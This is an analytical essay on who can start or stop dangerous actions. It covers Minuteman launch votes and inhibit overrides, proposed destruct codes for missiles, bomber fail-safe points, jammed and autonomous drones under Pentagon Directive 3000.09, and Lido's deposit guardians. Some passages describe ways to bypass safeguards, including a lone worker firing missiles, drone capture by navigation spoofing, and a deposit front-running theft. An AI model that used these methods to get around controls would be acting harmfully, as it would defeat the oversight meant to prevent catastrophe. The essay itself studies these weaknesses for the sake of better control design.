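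To fire, both officers turn their switches at the same moment. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the Minuteman II's two key switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. The current Minuteman III has a key and three other switches that the crew must turn together. The Albuquerque Journal's eyewitness report of a demonstration describes two operators using both hands in unison.

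A successful key turn sends one launch vote. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, the vote can go to any number of the squadron's missiles, but they will not launch until a second vote arrives from another centre or an airborne command post. In the first Minuteman model, as Baylor (2016) describes in *A Simulation of Minuteman Trajectories*, the final countdown began once two votes had arrived and any planned delays had run out. Below the president, the start threshold is therefore two crews, which means four people if both votes come from the ground.

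Those four people may not act entirely independently. In 1961 a committee under James Fletcher reviewed the missile's safety before the Air Force deployed it. In the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), the committee warned against treating the actions of people in similar surroundings as independent events, noting that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. It also recommended a simple wall between the two officers in each centre, so that neither could coerce the other during a launch.

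One person might even have been able to bypass the voting. In the original design, each silo's equipment recorded which centre had voted and ignored further votes from it. But the committee found that a maintenance worker alone in a silo could read the launch codes, generate two votes and, given enough time, fire the whole squadron. It called for more guards and for equipment that would erase the codes as soon as anyone opened it.

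### The inhibit command and its override

In the first design, two votes launched all 50 missiles in a squadron. An appendix to the U.S. Air Force report, based on a study by John Bower of the RAND Corporation, explains the reasoning. The two officers in one crew might send a launch command through error, confusion or disloyalty, so crews could put the missiles on hold with an inhibit command. A hostile agent could use the same command to block a genuine launch, so a second launch command started the countdown regardless of the inhibit.

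The design also allowed a single surviving centre to launch the squadron's missiles after a six-hour delay, so that they could still be used if an attack destroyed the other four centres. A single vote therefore seems to have started a timer that other crews could stop.

| What the crews do, in the 1961 design | What the missiles do |
|---|---|
| One crew votes to launch and nobody else acts | Launch after six hours |
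| One crew votes to launch and another inhibits | Hold |
| One crew votes to launch, another inhibits and a third votes to launch | Begin the countdown |
| Two crews vote to launch | Begin the countdown |

The override makes it much harder for saboteurs to block a launch. Suppose each of the five crews independently has a 1% chance of being under hostile control. If a single inhibit command were final, there would be a 4.9% chance that saboteurs could block the squadron's launch. With the override, any two loyal crews can launch, so saboteurs would have to control at least four of the five crews, which has a chance of about one in 20 million.

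But two hostile crews can use the same rule to launch over the objections of the other three. The chance that at least two crews are hostile is about 0.1%, and the inhibit command doesn't reduce it, because the command protects only against one crew acting alone.

The Fletcher Committee found a dangerous flaw in this arrangement. An inhibit command held the missiles but did not erase the launch vote that had prompted it. Until somebody took action at each silo, one more vote from a different centre would launch them, so stopping a launch had lowered the threshold for starting one from two crews to one. Some crews might not have known that the missiles were in this state. The committee expected officers in such an emergency to be "quite trigger happy" and thought one of them might respond to any message that sounded urgent.

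The committee wanted the missiles to reset themselves after a short delay, provided that no single officer could block a launch permanently. Its main recommendation included cancelling a lone vote automatically and showing crews when a vote was pending. Bower and engineers at Boeing similarly favoured letting a lone vote lapse after about five minutes, and Bower proposed dropping the inhibit command. A vote that expires by itself does not need a command to cancel it, and a saboteur could misuse such a command.

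Expiring votes created a different problem, because a crew that had lost the other four centres could never launch. Bower's solution was an electronic roll call, in which the silos would accept one centre's vote alone if no other centre replied. That would have removed the six-hour wait, but it would also have lowered the start threshold whenever the other four centres were silent. An attacker who had taken over one centre could have tried to cut off the others in order to launch alone.

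It is unclear how many of these changes the Air Force made, or whether the missiles that went on alert in 1962 had the six-hour timer. The Air Force did keep the inhibit command. *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (Cannon, 2018) describes the console of about 1968, which had an inhibit switch beside the launch switch. Crews normally left the plastic cover over these switches open, because a safety rule required instant access to the inhibit switch. According to Wiese, several centres can still override a single centre that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. An officer in the same account says that one crew "can't launch by themselves", which suggests that a lone vote no longer leads to a launch, however much time passes.

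Crews also had cruder ways to stop a launch. Blair (2015), a former launch officer and later Princeton researcher, cites a 1962 checklist for a malfunction in which about half the conditions for launch had been met. The crew was to start calibrating the missile, which would block a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. If that was not enough, Blair writes, a security team would park its truck on top of the silo. When the lid slid open, the truck was supposed to fall in and crush the missile. Teams parked trucks on silos several times during the Cold War, sometimes because of false signs that a launch was under way.

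### When the missiles lose contact

The Fletcher Committee also had to decide what would happen by default if no signal arrived. It considered stationing people beside every silo to switch on the launch circuits by hand, but the Air Force estimated that this would double the missiles' operating cost over five years. The committee settled for switches in the launch centres, although it recognized that putting them farther from the missiles made sabotage easier.

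Each centre would send a continuous tone to its ten missiles to keep them safe, and the crew would enable a missile by turning its tone off. Cutting a missile's cable would therefore also enable it. The U.S. Air Force report calls this "fail-enabled" and explains that with a fail-safe design, one explosion that cut the cables around a centre would disable all ten of its missiles. Cannon describes such tone switches in the first Minuteman centres, so the Air Force evidently adopted the idea.

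The arrangement was only partly fail-deadly, because silence removed one safeguard but the missiles still needed launch votes. Cronk (2010) reported in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* that a fault in October 2010 cut communication between 50 Minuteman missiles and a control centre in Wyoming for nearly 45 minutes. The crews isolated the fault and restored normal operations.

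The United States has no automatic trigger that would launch its missiles if all their commanders were dead, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch command after an attack, although experts disagree about how automatic it is.

### The code of eight zeros

Counting votes cannot show whether a launch is authorized, because two crews obeying the president send the same signals as two crews acting on their own. An unlock code that arrives only with the president's order would distinguish the two cases, but Blair argues that Minuteman crews did not need one until 1977. Before then, he writes, they enabled the missiles with a panel set to eight zeros, a setting every crew knew.

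The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, stating that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair replied with the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 manual shows a panel with eight code switches, which crews were to keep at zero under normal conditions. The launch checklist included a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. By March 1978 the manual had a new step for inserting an unlock code before turning the switch.

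An official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, supports the main part of Blair's account. It describes a programme called Rivet Save that removed the enable code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". After that, the code would arrive in the message that authorized the launch. Before the change, the crews had held everything they needed to launch without the president, even if the Air Force had some technical reason to deny that anyone "used" the zeros.

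The command made the change mainly to save money by having fewer officers cover the same shifts. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* reports that Rivet Save reduced the number of crew members by a third. One officer could now sleep during a shift, so the command needed a technical barrier to replace a second person who was awake. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the rule that two people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls. This had weakened the protection behind the start threshold, even though the formal threshold had not changed.

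### Why nobody can stop a missile in flight

There may still be time to change a launch order before a missile leaves its silo. In the original design, a squadron could fire its missiles at intervals, with delays of up to half an hour. The Fletcher Committee saw a safety reason for being able to interrupt the sequence, in case the war plan was wrong or somebody had fired the first missiles by mistake. The enable switches it proposed would have allowed such an interruption.

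After lift-off, nobody can recall, divert or destroy a Minuteman. Test missiles, however, usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile goes off course. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, notes that an officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II during a test. After the explosion aboard the space shuttle Challenger, an officer destroyed its boosters by remote control.

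General Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command, opposed putting a recall or self-destruct device on operational missiles. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes his warning that such a device would allow "knowledge agents to 'dud'" the weapon, meaning that people with inside knowledge could make it useless. The command also feared that the Soviet Union might learn how to blow up all the missiles in flight.

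This kind of sabotage would do far more harm than a false shutdown at a refinery. Someone who stole the right codes might disable hundreds of missiles, and the owner might not discover the theft until it tried to launch the missiles.

The 1971 Accidents Agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union each to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any nuclear weapon it launched by accident. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that neither the agreement's text nor later meetings had removed this duty, yet the United States had built no means of carrying it out. He searched military and contractors' archives and found no official study of a recall device.

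### Frankel's destruct codes

Frankel proposed a system that would detect a launch, report it to a control centre, and let whoever had the authority to launch the missile send it a destruct code by satellite. The design was fail-deadly, meaning the missile would continue to its target if no code arrived, so an enemy could not stop it just by jamming the link.

The destruct code would be a random number, with a copy stored inside the missile. An enemy who intercepted one random number would learn nothing about the next, whereas an intercepted encrypted sentence may help an enemy decode later messages. Frankel's example uses 32 binary digits, which gives about 4.3 billion possible codes.

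A computer could generate every possible code within seconds, so the missile must limit how many it checks. Frankel would open its receiver only briefly and allow only a few attempts. If there are N possible codes and the missile checks n of them, the chance of a correct guess is n/N. With 100 attempts, that is about one in 43 million. If an enemy made 100 attempts against each of 400 missiles, all with different codes, the chance of destroying at least one would be about one in 107,000.

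The slow radio link offers further protection. In Frankel's design, it would carry 160 bits, or five codes, a second. Even if the missile listened for ten minutes and allowed unlimited attempts, an enemy could try only 3,000 codes, with about a one in 1.4 million chance of finding the right one. The designers could also vary the listening time, the radio frequency and the position of the code within the message.

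The owner would need to change the codes regularly in case a spy had copied them. The missile could generate a new code and disguise it with a second random number, the key, which the control centre also holds. In Frankel's six-digit illustration, the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The equipment compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends the result, 010011. The control centre compares that with the key in the same way to recover 011010. Someone who intercepts the message but lacks the key has only a random number.

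To guard against espionage, Frankel proposed splitting each code among several centres, so that no single one could destroy a missile. Any n of the m parts could be enough to rebuild the code, so the system would still work if some centres were lost. This raises the stop threshold from one centre to n. Suppose there are five centres, any three of which are enough, and each independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. A spy then has a 0.1% chance of being able to assemble a code, compared with 23% if every centre held the whole code. If each centre has an 80% chance of sending its part in time, the destruct order succeeds 94% of the time. Requiring all five parts would reduce that to 33%.

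Frankel accepted that no arrangement could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Frankel therefore added a disable code, which would permanently switch off the missile's ability to respond to a destruct order. The destruct system would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided on war, the control centre could send the disable code before or after launch, making a stolen destruct code useless.

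### Espionage, complexity and the temptation to launch early

The disable code answers much of Power's objection, because it prevents a saboteur from stopping a country's missiles when the country most needs them to work. But the code must also be kept secret, since a traitor who obtained it could remove the stop and then launch without authorization. Frankel suggested keeping the disable codes at a high level of command even if officers lower down held the launch codes, so that those officers could not remove the stop from a launch of their own. The threshold for removing a stop should be at least as high as the threshold for starting the action, or the stop gives no protection against the people it is meant to restrain.

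The disable code also has to reach the missiles. Frankel expected destruct orders to be needed mainly when communications were intact, since an accidental launch would probably not coincide with an all-out attack. But the disable code is for wartime, when satellites and control centres may already be gone. Sending it before launch avoids that difficulty, but the chance to recall the missiles then ends sooner.

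Added complexity is harder to assess. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were very uncomfortable with destruct devices, chiefly because the devices might make the weapons less reliable. Even so, they tended to prefer destruct devices to locks that would stop a commander from firing without a code. Frankel calculated that a satellite transmitter would need no more than 12 watts, so the radio was ordinary technology. The main costs would be launching satellites and adding antennas and receivers to the part of the missile that carries the warhead.

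His odds of one in 43 million cover only an enemy who guesses, and leave out faulty wiring, a dishonest technician or a mistake during a test. The Fletcher Committee had made this criticism of Minuteman's safety figures in 1961, arguing that the chance of overlooking the worst type of failure was much higher than the tiny probabilities engineers quoted. It also observed that major accidents happened most often during tests and exercises, when people had removed some of the safeguards. A destruct system would need regular tests and code changes on every missile. Power's concern about insiders is therefore still more serious than the one about outsiders with radios.

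A recall device might also tempt a president to launch too early. American leaders can order a launch when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. Frankel thought the device would give them about 20 more minutes to check the warning and would make a threat to launch some of the missiles more credible. He acknowledged the argument that a president might use it to "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but he thought this unlikely given the previous 40 years.

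Suppose a president who received a false warning would launch 1% of the time without a recall device, and the device fails one time in ten. The device then makes an accidental attack less likely unless the temptation to rely on it raises the chance of launching above 10%. But this calculation leaves out the other country's reaction. Its radar would detect the missile before the owner destroyed it, and the country might fire back before seeing the explosion.

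For that reason, Frankel thought quietly disarming the warhead would not be enough. The owner would also have to notify the other country, give it the missile's position and path, and destroy the weapon visibly. He even considered setting off a very small nuclear explosion in space, because satellites could detect the X-rays and confirm that the warhead was gone.

Raising the threshold for launching would avoid some of these problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a think tank, published a proposal to let the president order a delayed response, called "decide under attack". It argues that a president under time pressure could respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. Costlow, in a reply to the physicist Frank von Hippel, defends keeping the option of a quick launch, arguing that it helps deter an attack. The disagreement is over whether the deterrence is worth the added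 risk of a mistake.

### Later attempts to revive the idea

The idea has resurfaced since the Cold War. Cole (2001) reported in *Strategic Weapons* that the former senator Sam Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to install self-destruct devices. Nunn thought they would protect against accidental or unauthorized launches more cheaply and effectively than a missile defence system.

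In September 2024 the magazine IEEE Spectrum published the article by Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, the head of a technology company. They argue that officials have greatly underestimated how well engineers can now protect the missiles' electronics and radio links. They want the Pentagon to include a way to disarm missiles in flight in Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman III. They give Sentinel's estimated cost as $140 billion.

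The proposed missile would receive messages but send none. Its owner would load the codes and instructions just before launch, so an enemy who had studied the design would still lack them. A controller could signal the missile during its five-minute powered climb and the 20 to 25 minutes of unpowered flight that follow. As the warhead re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas around it would block radio signals until the last few seconds. Depending on the stage of flight, the missile might destroy itself, turn towards outer space or disarm its warhead.

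Allen and Levin support their case with a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the warning was false. They argue that if he had trusted it and the Soviet Union had retaliated, his superiors would have discovered the error within minutes and had no way to correct it.

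The article's proposal protects better against hackers than against insiders. Stronger encryption makes it harder to forge an order, but it does not stop an official who legitimately holds the key from misusing it. The proposal also assumes that nobody has tampered with the missile's microchips. Frankel's split codes and disable code address the insider problem more directly, but Allen and Levin include neither.

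The Air Force does not appear to have given their article a detailed public reply. Much of the current argument about nuclear launches concerns the president. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, reformers now focus on preventing an unwise first strike rather than an unauthorized launch. Frankel's device would let a president reverse a mistake, but it would do little to prevent an unwise first strike because nobody else could use it to overrule the president.

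## Bombers and drones that lose contact with their commanders

A bomber takes hours to reach a distant target, so its commanders can recall it after takeoff, which they can't do with a Minuteman missile after launch. But the crew may hear nothing from them because the radio has failed, an enemy is jamming it or nobody is left to transmit. The commanders therefore have to decide in advance what the crew should do if it hears nothing. In the 1950s, the US Air Force decided that the crew should turn back. Jamming in Ukraine has led some designers to make drones that continue their missions when they lose contact.

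### The fail-safe point

In 1958 the Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. In the *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, later published by the State Department, its chief of staff complained of poor early warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch the bombers on alert. The Air Force's answer was a "Fail Safe" concept, under which bombers could take off on an uncertain warning, with an assurance that they would not continue to their targets unless specifically told to.

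President Eisenhower approved the system that year, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. The system's official name was Positive Control, which meant that bombers needed a new order after takeoff before they could attack. The missile force later used the same phrase for its ability to launch when ordered.

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes how the Strategic Air Command controlled its bombers. It sent orders to any or all of some 70 bases, and the crews took off towards a Fail Safe point that varied with every mission. Crews had to turn around and fly home if they reached that point without coded follow-up orders, and even those who received orders to go on had to check them with base command.

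The procedure divides one dangerous action into two steps. Takeoff is reversible, so it can have a low start threshold, while the attack needs a second decision. This protects against starting a war because of a false alarm. The Air Force accepted the risk that some crews might turn back during a real war because a genuine order had not reached them.

Requiring an order to attack was a good trade-off. Suppose 100 bombers are in the air and each has an independent 1% chance of missing a radio message. If the crews need an order to attack, on average one bomber will miss a real war. If they attack unless they hear a recall, there is a 63% chance that at least one will bomb its target after a false alarm.

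Radio failures are not always independent, however. An enemy who jammed the right frequencies could have turned back many bombers at once. Moving the Fail Safe point for every mission would have made this harder. After 1962, the United States had Minuteman missiles on alert, so it did not rely on bombers alone to retaliate.

### What a drone can do when its link fails

A remotely piloted drone has no crew aboard to decide what to do if it loses contact, so its software must include a response before takeoff. The drone can return, wait for the link to come back, destroy itself or continue.

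| Response to a lost link | Advantage for the owner | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Saves the drone and spares people near the target | Ends the mission, and may learn where the drone came from |
| Wait, usually by circling | Keeps the mission possible if the link comes back | Delays the attack until the fuel or battery runs low |
| Destroy itself | Keeps the drone's equipment out of enemy hands | Destroys the drone without firing at it |
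| Continue | Completes the mission | Cannot end the attack, but can stop the owner from calling it off |

Designers can combine these responses, for example by making a drone circle for ten minutes and then fly home. How a drone stops also matters, because one that destroys itself over a town may kill people there, and one that circles until its battery dies may fall with a live warhead.

Returning home also requires the drone to know where it is. In December 2011 Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed its control link and then sent it false satellite-navigation signals, so that the autopilot landed it in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. If the engineer was right, Iran used the drone's safety procedure to capture it.

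If a drone stops by default when it loses contact with its commanders, an enemy can stop it by jamming its communications. A saboteur could do the same to a fail-safe power-grid agent. Encryption can prevent an outsider from impersonating the operator, but it cannot get the operator's message through a jammed channel. Requiring three operators to agree before calling off an attack would not help either, because the drone would stop without hearing from any of them.

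A jammer's veto is limited because the jammer has a limited range and its transmissions let opponents locate and attack it. The veto also does less harm to the drone's owner than a veto over the power-grid agent would, since the owner can often send another drone. But if jamming stops most of an army's attacks, the army has a strong reason to change what its drones do by default when they lose contact.

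### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use large numbers of first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link, often into the target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes. The link is also weakest near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and hills or buildings block the signal.

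One solution is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone follows it for the last few hundred metres even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. With it, an army needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

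The improvement may be smaller for good pilots. An official at Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology agency, told Reuters in October 2024 that most units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time and that AI could raise this to about 80%, which would roughly double the rate instead of at least quadrupling it. Neither set of figures comes from a controlled trial, and pilots may use the more expensive drones on clear days or against easier targets.

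These drones were rare at first. According to Bondar, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it acquired. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

Some drones continue without a signal for longer than the last few hundred metres. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. The service said some of them lost their signal and switched to following a planned route with the help of AI.

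Much less is known about autonomous attacks on the wrong target. Neither army publishes a count of them, and one can't be calculated from a hit rate. A 75% hit rate means that one drone in four misses, but a drone that misses may have crashed in an empty field or followed the wrong vehicle after smoke or trees hid the right one.

Terminal guidance moves the last human decision earlier. A pilot with a working link can steer away until impact, for instance after seeing a child beside the vehicle. If the link to a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour fails 500 metres from the target, the last chance to stop comes 18 seconds before impact. For a drone that follows a planned route without a link, it could come an hour before. The stop threshold may still be one on paper, but nobody can stop the drone after that moment.

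Both armies also fly some drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and is unaffected by radio jamming. The pilot can call off the attack until the end, and the enemy can't stop it by jamming. The cable limits the drone's range, though, and can snag or break, so the designer must still choose what the drone does by default when that happens.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

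The Pentagon set American policy on these weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that follows a tank its pilot has marked would probably count as semi-autonomous, since the definition covers some "fire and forget" munitions.

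The directive requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military puts it into use. Two of the officials take part both times. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defences against sudden attacks. The approvals apply to a type of weapon, and the directive doesn't specify how many people must approve a particular attack or agree to stop one.

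The directive's main rule on stopping is that a weapon must complete an engagement within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A jammed weapon cannot get that input, so it has to stop outside those limits (a fail-safe default), but the directive permits it to continue without contact while it is within them (a fail-deadly default).

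Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, and the military must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. For weapons classed as operator-supervised, an operator must be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. None of these provisions specifies how deactivation should work when the communications link is down.

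The earlier version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) stated that if an uncrewed craft carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost its communications link, the weapon could not choose a target that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version still defines semi-autonomous weapons in a way that excludes choosing new targets, but it omits the explicit instruction to designers about lost communications.

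| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | On or at the crewed vessel or base they defend | May be elsewhere, and may defend uncrewed craft |
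| Urgent waiver of senior review | Names three officials, joined by "and", who may request it | Any one of four officials may request it |

In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, welcomes several of the changes. He concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. He also notes that the old exemption for supervised defences required people to be close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new text removes that condition. Someone beside the weapon could stop it even if an enemy jammed the radio, so the change makes stopping it depend more on the radio link.

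Another weak point is that the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in urgent cases, which leaves the decision to one official who requests the waiver and another who grants it. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole carried over from the 2012 policy.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed that text as the most recent update.

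The memorandum sets two goals that conflict when an enemy jams a drone. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It also directs national security agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. If a drone turns back when it loses contact, an enemy can disable it by jamming, but if it continues, its commanders can't monitor or correct it.

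*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a defence bill approved by a Senate committee in June would require a means of intervention or termination and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". "Fail-safe" has a different meaning here than in the bomber procedure, since manual control of a distant drone needs the link that jamming cuts. The bill would also create a repository of system failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing evidence on errors. Its passage was uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

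### Turning back or going on

People who want weapons to keep operating after losing contact argue that an American force in the western Pacific may have to fight without reliable communications. A May 2025 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical" for this reason. It says the important human judgment is the decision to authorize force, which comes before the weapon is deployed. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, yet its commander remains responsible for firing it. The directive similarly counts jamming among the causes of failure but adds that minimizing failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

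Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) makes the opposing case, warning that autonomous weapons could put civilians in grave danger. On this view, a decision made before launch is not enough, because the facts can change while the weapon is in flight. Soldiers may surrender, or a bus may stop beside the target. A person would also most want to intervene when the causes of failure listed in the directive arise, such as software errors, decoys and spoofing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the Pentagon's deadline, also called for building human control into the weapons instead of relying on definitions.

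Much of the disagreement is about how far a launch decision can be trusted later. Suppose hitting a legitimate target is worth one unit, hitting the wrong target does H units of harm, and q is the chance that the weapon will hit the wrong target if it continues. Continuing is better than turning back if 1 − q is greater than qH, or equivalently if q is below 1/(1 + H). If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a successful one is good, a drone should continue only when the chance of error is below 4.8%.

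A drone following a tank that its pilot marked 18 seconds ago may well meet that test. A drone that has spent an hour searching for its own target is much less likely to, because it relies on old information and on its software's ability to recognize the target. For a nuclear bomber, H is very large. If bombing a city after a false alarm were a million times worse than one bomber failing to take part in a real war, the crew would need odds better than a million to one that the war was real.

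The comparison with artillery therefore works for terminal guidance but not for long searches. A shell lands within a minute or two, near where the crew aimed it, and does not choose a target in flight.

### Limits of time and area

A middle course is to let a drone continue without its link, but only briefly and in a small area. Suppose that, on average, one vehicle that the software could mistake for a target enters each square kilometre every ten hours, and that the software mistakes 5% of these vehicles for targets. A drone that watches one square kilometre for three minutes has about a one in 4,000 chance of choosing a wrong target. If it watches 100 square kilometres for an hour, it will encounter about ten such vehicles, and the chance rises to 39%.

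A time limit is easier to enforce under attack than an area limit. A drone can carry its own clock, which a jammer cannot reach. It needs to know its position to obey an area limit, and an enemy who jams the control link may also jam or falsify satellite navigation. Cameras that compare the ground with a stored map can help, though they work less well over water, at night or where shelling has changed the landscape. A short time limit also restricts how far a lost drone can stray. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can travel five kilometres in three minutes.

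Neither limit restores commanders' ability to stop a jammed drone. If soldiers surrender one minute into a three-minute window, their opponents still cannot call it off. The drone also needs a safe way to end its flight when the window closes, or the limit will leave armed drones lying in fields.

The directive requires the limits to suit "commander and operator intentions" but sets no maximum, so a commander could allow a search of a whole province for several days. A maximum that only a more senior officer could extend would stop a commander from doing this alone. It would also need to apply to the software that supplies the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs which combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike are now part of the weapon. If such a program sends the same mistaken target to 50 drones, all 50 may attack the wrong place while each stays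 within its own limits.

The lost-communications rule of 2012 could be combined with these limits. A drone that lost its link could finish attacking a target that a person had already selected, if it could do so within a few minutes. It would have to turn back if it had no such target or lost sight of the one it had. Jamming would then do little to protect a tank that a pilot had already marked, but it would still prevent a drone from searching for new targets. The army would have to accept that loss, as the Air Force did with its bombers.

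## Blockchain systems that one guardian can pause

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of computers, and can hold and transfer digital money. Those computers reject any transaction that breaks the contract's rules, so the contract can enforce a threshold exactly. For example, a payment that needs four signatures will not go through with three.

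Lido pools its customers' ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and deposits it where it earns rewards. Four of six guardians must sign before Lido can make a deposit, but any one of them can pause deposits. A different committee can pause withdrawals only if three of its six members agree. Holders of Lido's LDO tokens, who together form its decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), vote on larger decisions.

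### A theft that needs one ether

Computers called validators confirm transactions on Ethereum. Whoever sets up a validator deposits 32 ether, earns rewards on it and names an address to receive withdrawals. Lido supplies the ether and uses outside companies, called node operators, to run the validators. An operator creates a key for each new validator, and Lido makes the deposit under that key, naming its own address for withdrawals.

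Lido's *Deposit Security Committee manual* describes how a dishonest operator could take control of ether that Lido deposits. The operator watches for Lido's deposit and, before it goes through, deposits one ether under the same key with a different withdrawal address. Ethereum keeps the first address it receives for a key, so Lido's 32 ether go to a validator whose withdrawals the operator controls. Lido's *Security Disclosures* lists a bug-bounty report of this flaw under October 6, 2021, and the DAO approved protection against it three weeks later.

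To prevent the theft, each guardian runs a program that compares the keys Lido is about to use with earlier deposits on Ethereum. If nobody has used those keys with another address, the program signs an approval that includes a fingerprint of the deposit record. If an operator makes a deposit after that, the fingerprint changes and Lido's contract rejects the approved deposit.

Innocent deposits by other people also change the fingerprint. *DSM 2.0*, a proposal to revise the system, counted 133 Lido transactions that had failed since May 2023 because the record had changed. These failures do little harm, since Lido can collect new signatures and try again.

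### Why one honest guardian is enough

Five of the six guardians are node operators, and the sixth is Lido's development team. If four of them conspired with a dishonest operator, they could knowingly approve a deposit to the wrong address. The contract would accept their signatures because it cannot detect a conspiracy. An honest guardian's program would find the operator's earlier deposit and broadcast a pause. Only two honest guardians might remain, so a stop threshold of three would give no protection.

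Suppose each of the six guardians independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least four are compromised is about one in 11,600. The chance that all six are compromised, leaving no honest guardian to pause deposits, is one in 64 million. But the guardians run the same program, so a bug in it could prevent all of them from noticing a problem.

A pause does not take effect immediately, so Lido also limits how fast conspirators could steal. Its manual gives the example of batches of at most 150 deposits, 150 blocks apart. The conspirators could steal up to 4,800 ether in the first batch, but because Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, an honest guardian would then have about half an hour to prevent a second.

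The DAO sets the actual limits. Lido's technical reference, *DepositSecurityModule*, gives an example with a gap of only 25 blocks, or five minutes, between batches. If a guardian took 12 minutes to respond, Lido would lose one batch with the half-hour gap and three batches, or 14,400 ether, with the five-minute gap. The longer gap would still let Lido deposit about 230,000 ether a day, so it need not slow honest deposits much.

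Only the contract's owner, the DAO, can resume deposits. azat_s's *CircuitBreaker* (2026), a proposal to the DAO, lists five days for a vote and at least four more for a mandatory waiting period, so a mistaken pause would probably last nine days or more. Delaying 4,800 ether for nine days costs customers about 3.6 ether in rewards at a yield of 3% a year. Preventing one theft of 4,800 ether would therefore offset the lost rewards from more than 1,300 such pauses, leaving aside any damage to Lido's reputation.

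That ratio is the best argument for letting one guardian pause deposits, despite the substantial risk that a saboteur could use the same power. If each guardian has a 5% chance of being compromised, there is a 26% chance that somebody hostile can pause deposits. Lido reduces this risk slightly by making each signed pause message expire after a set number of blocks, so nobody can save an old message and use it to stop deposits again after they have resumed.

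A guardian can also remove only the suspicious keys from the queue, which leaves everyone else's deposits running. *DSM 2.0* proposed this narrower stop because Lido was about to admit operators it did not know, and one bad operator should not be able to halt deposits for the rest.

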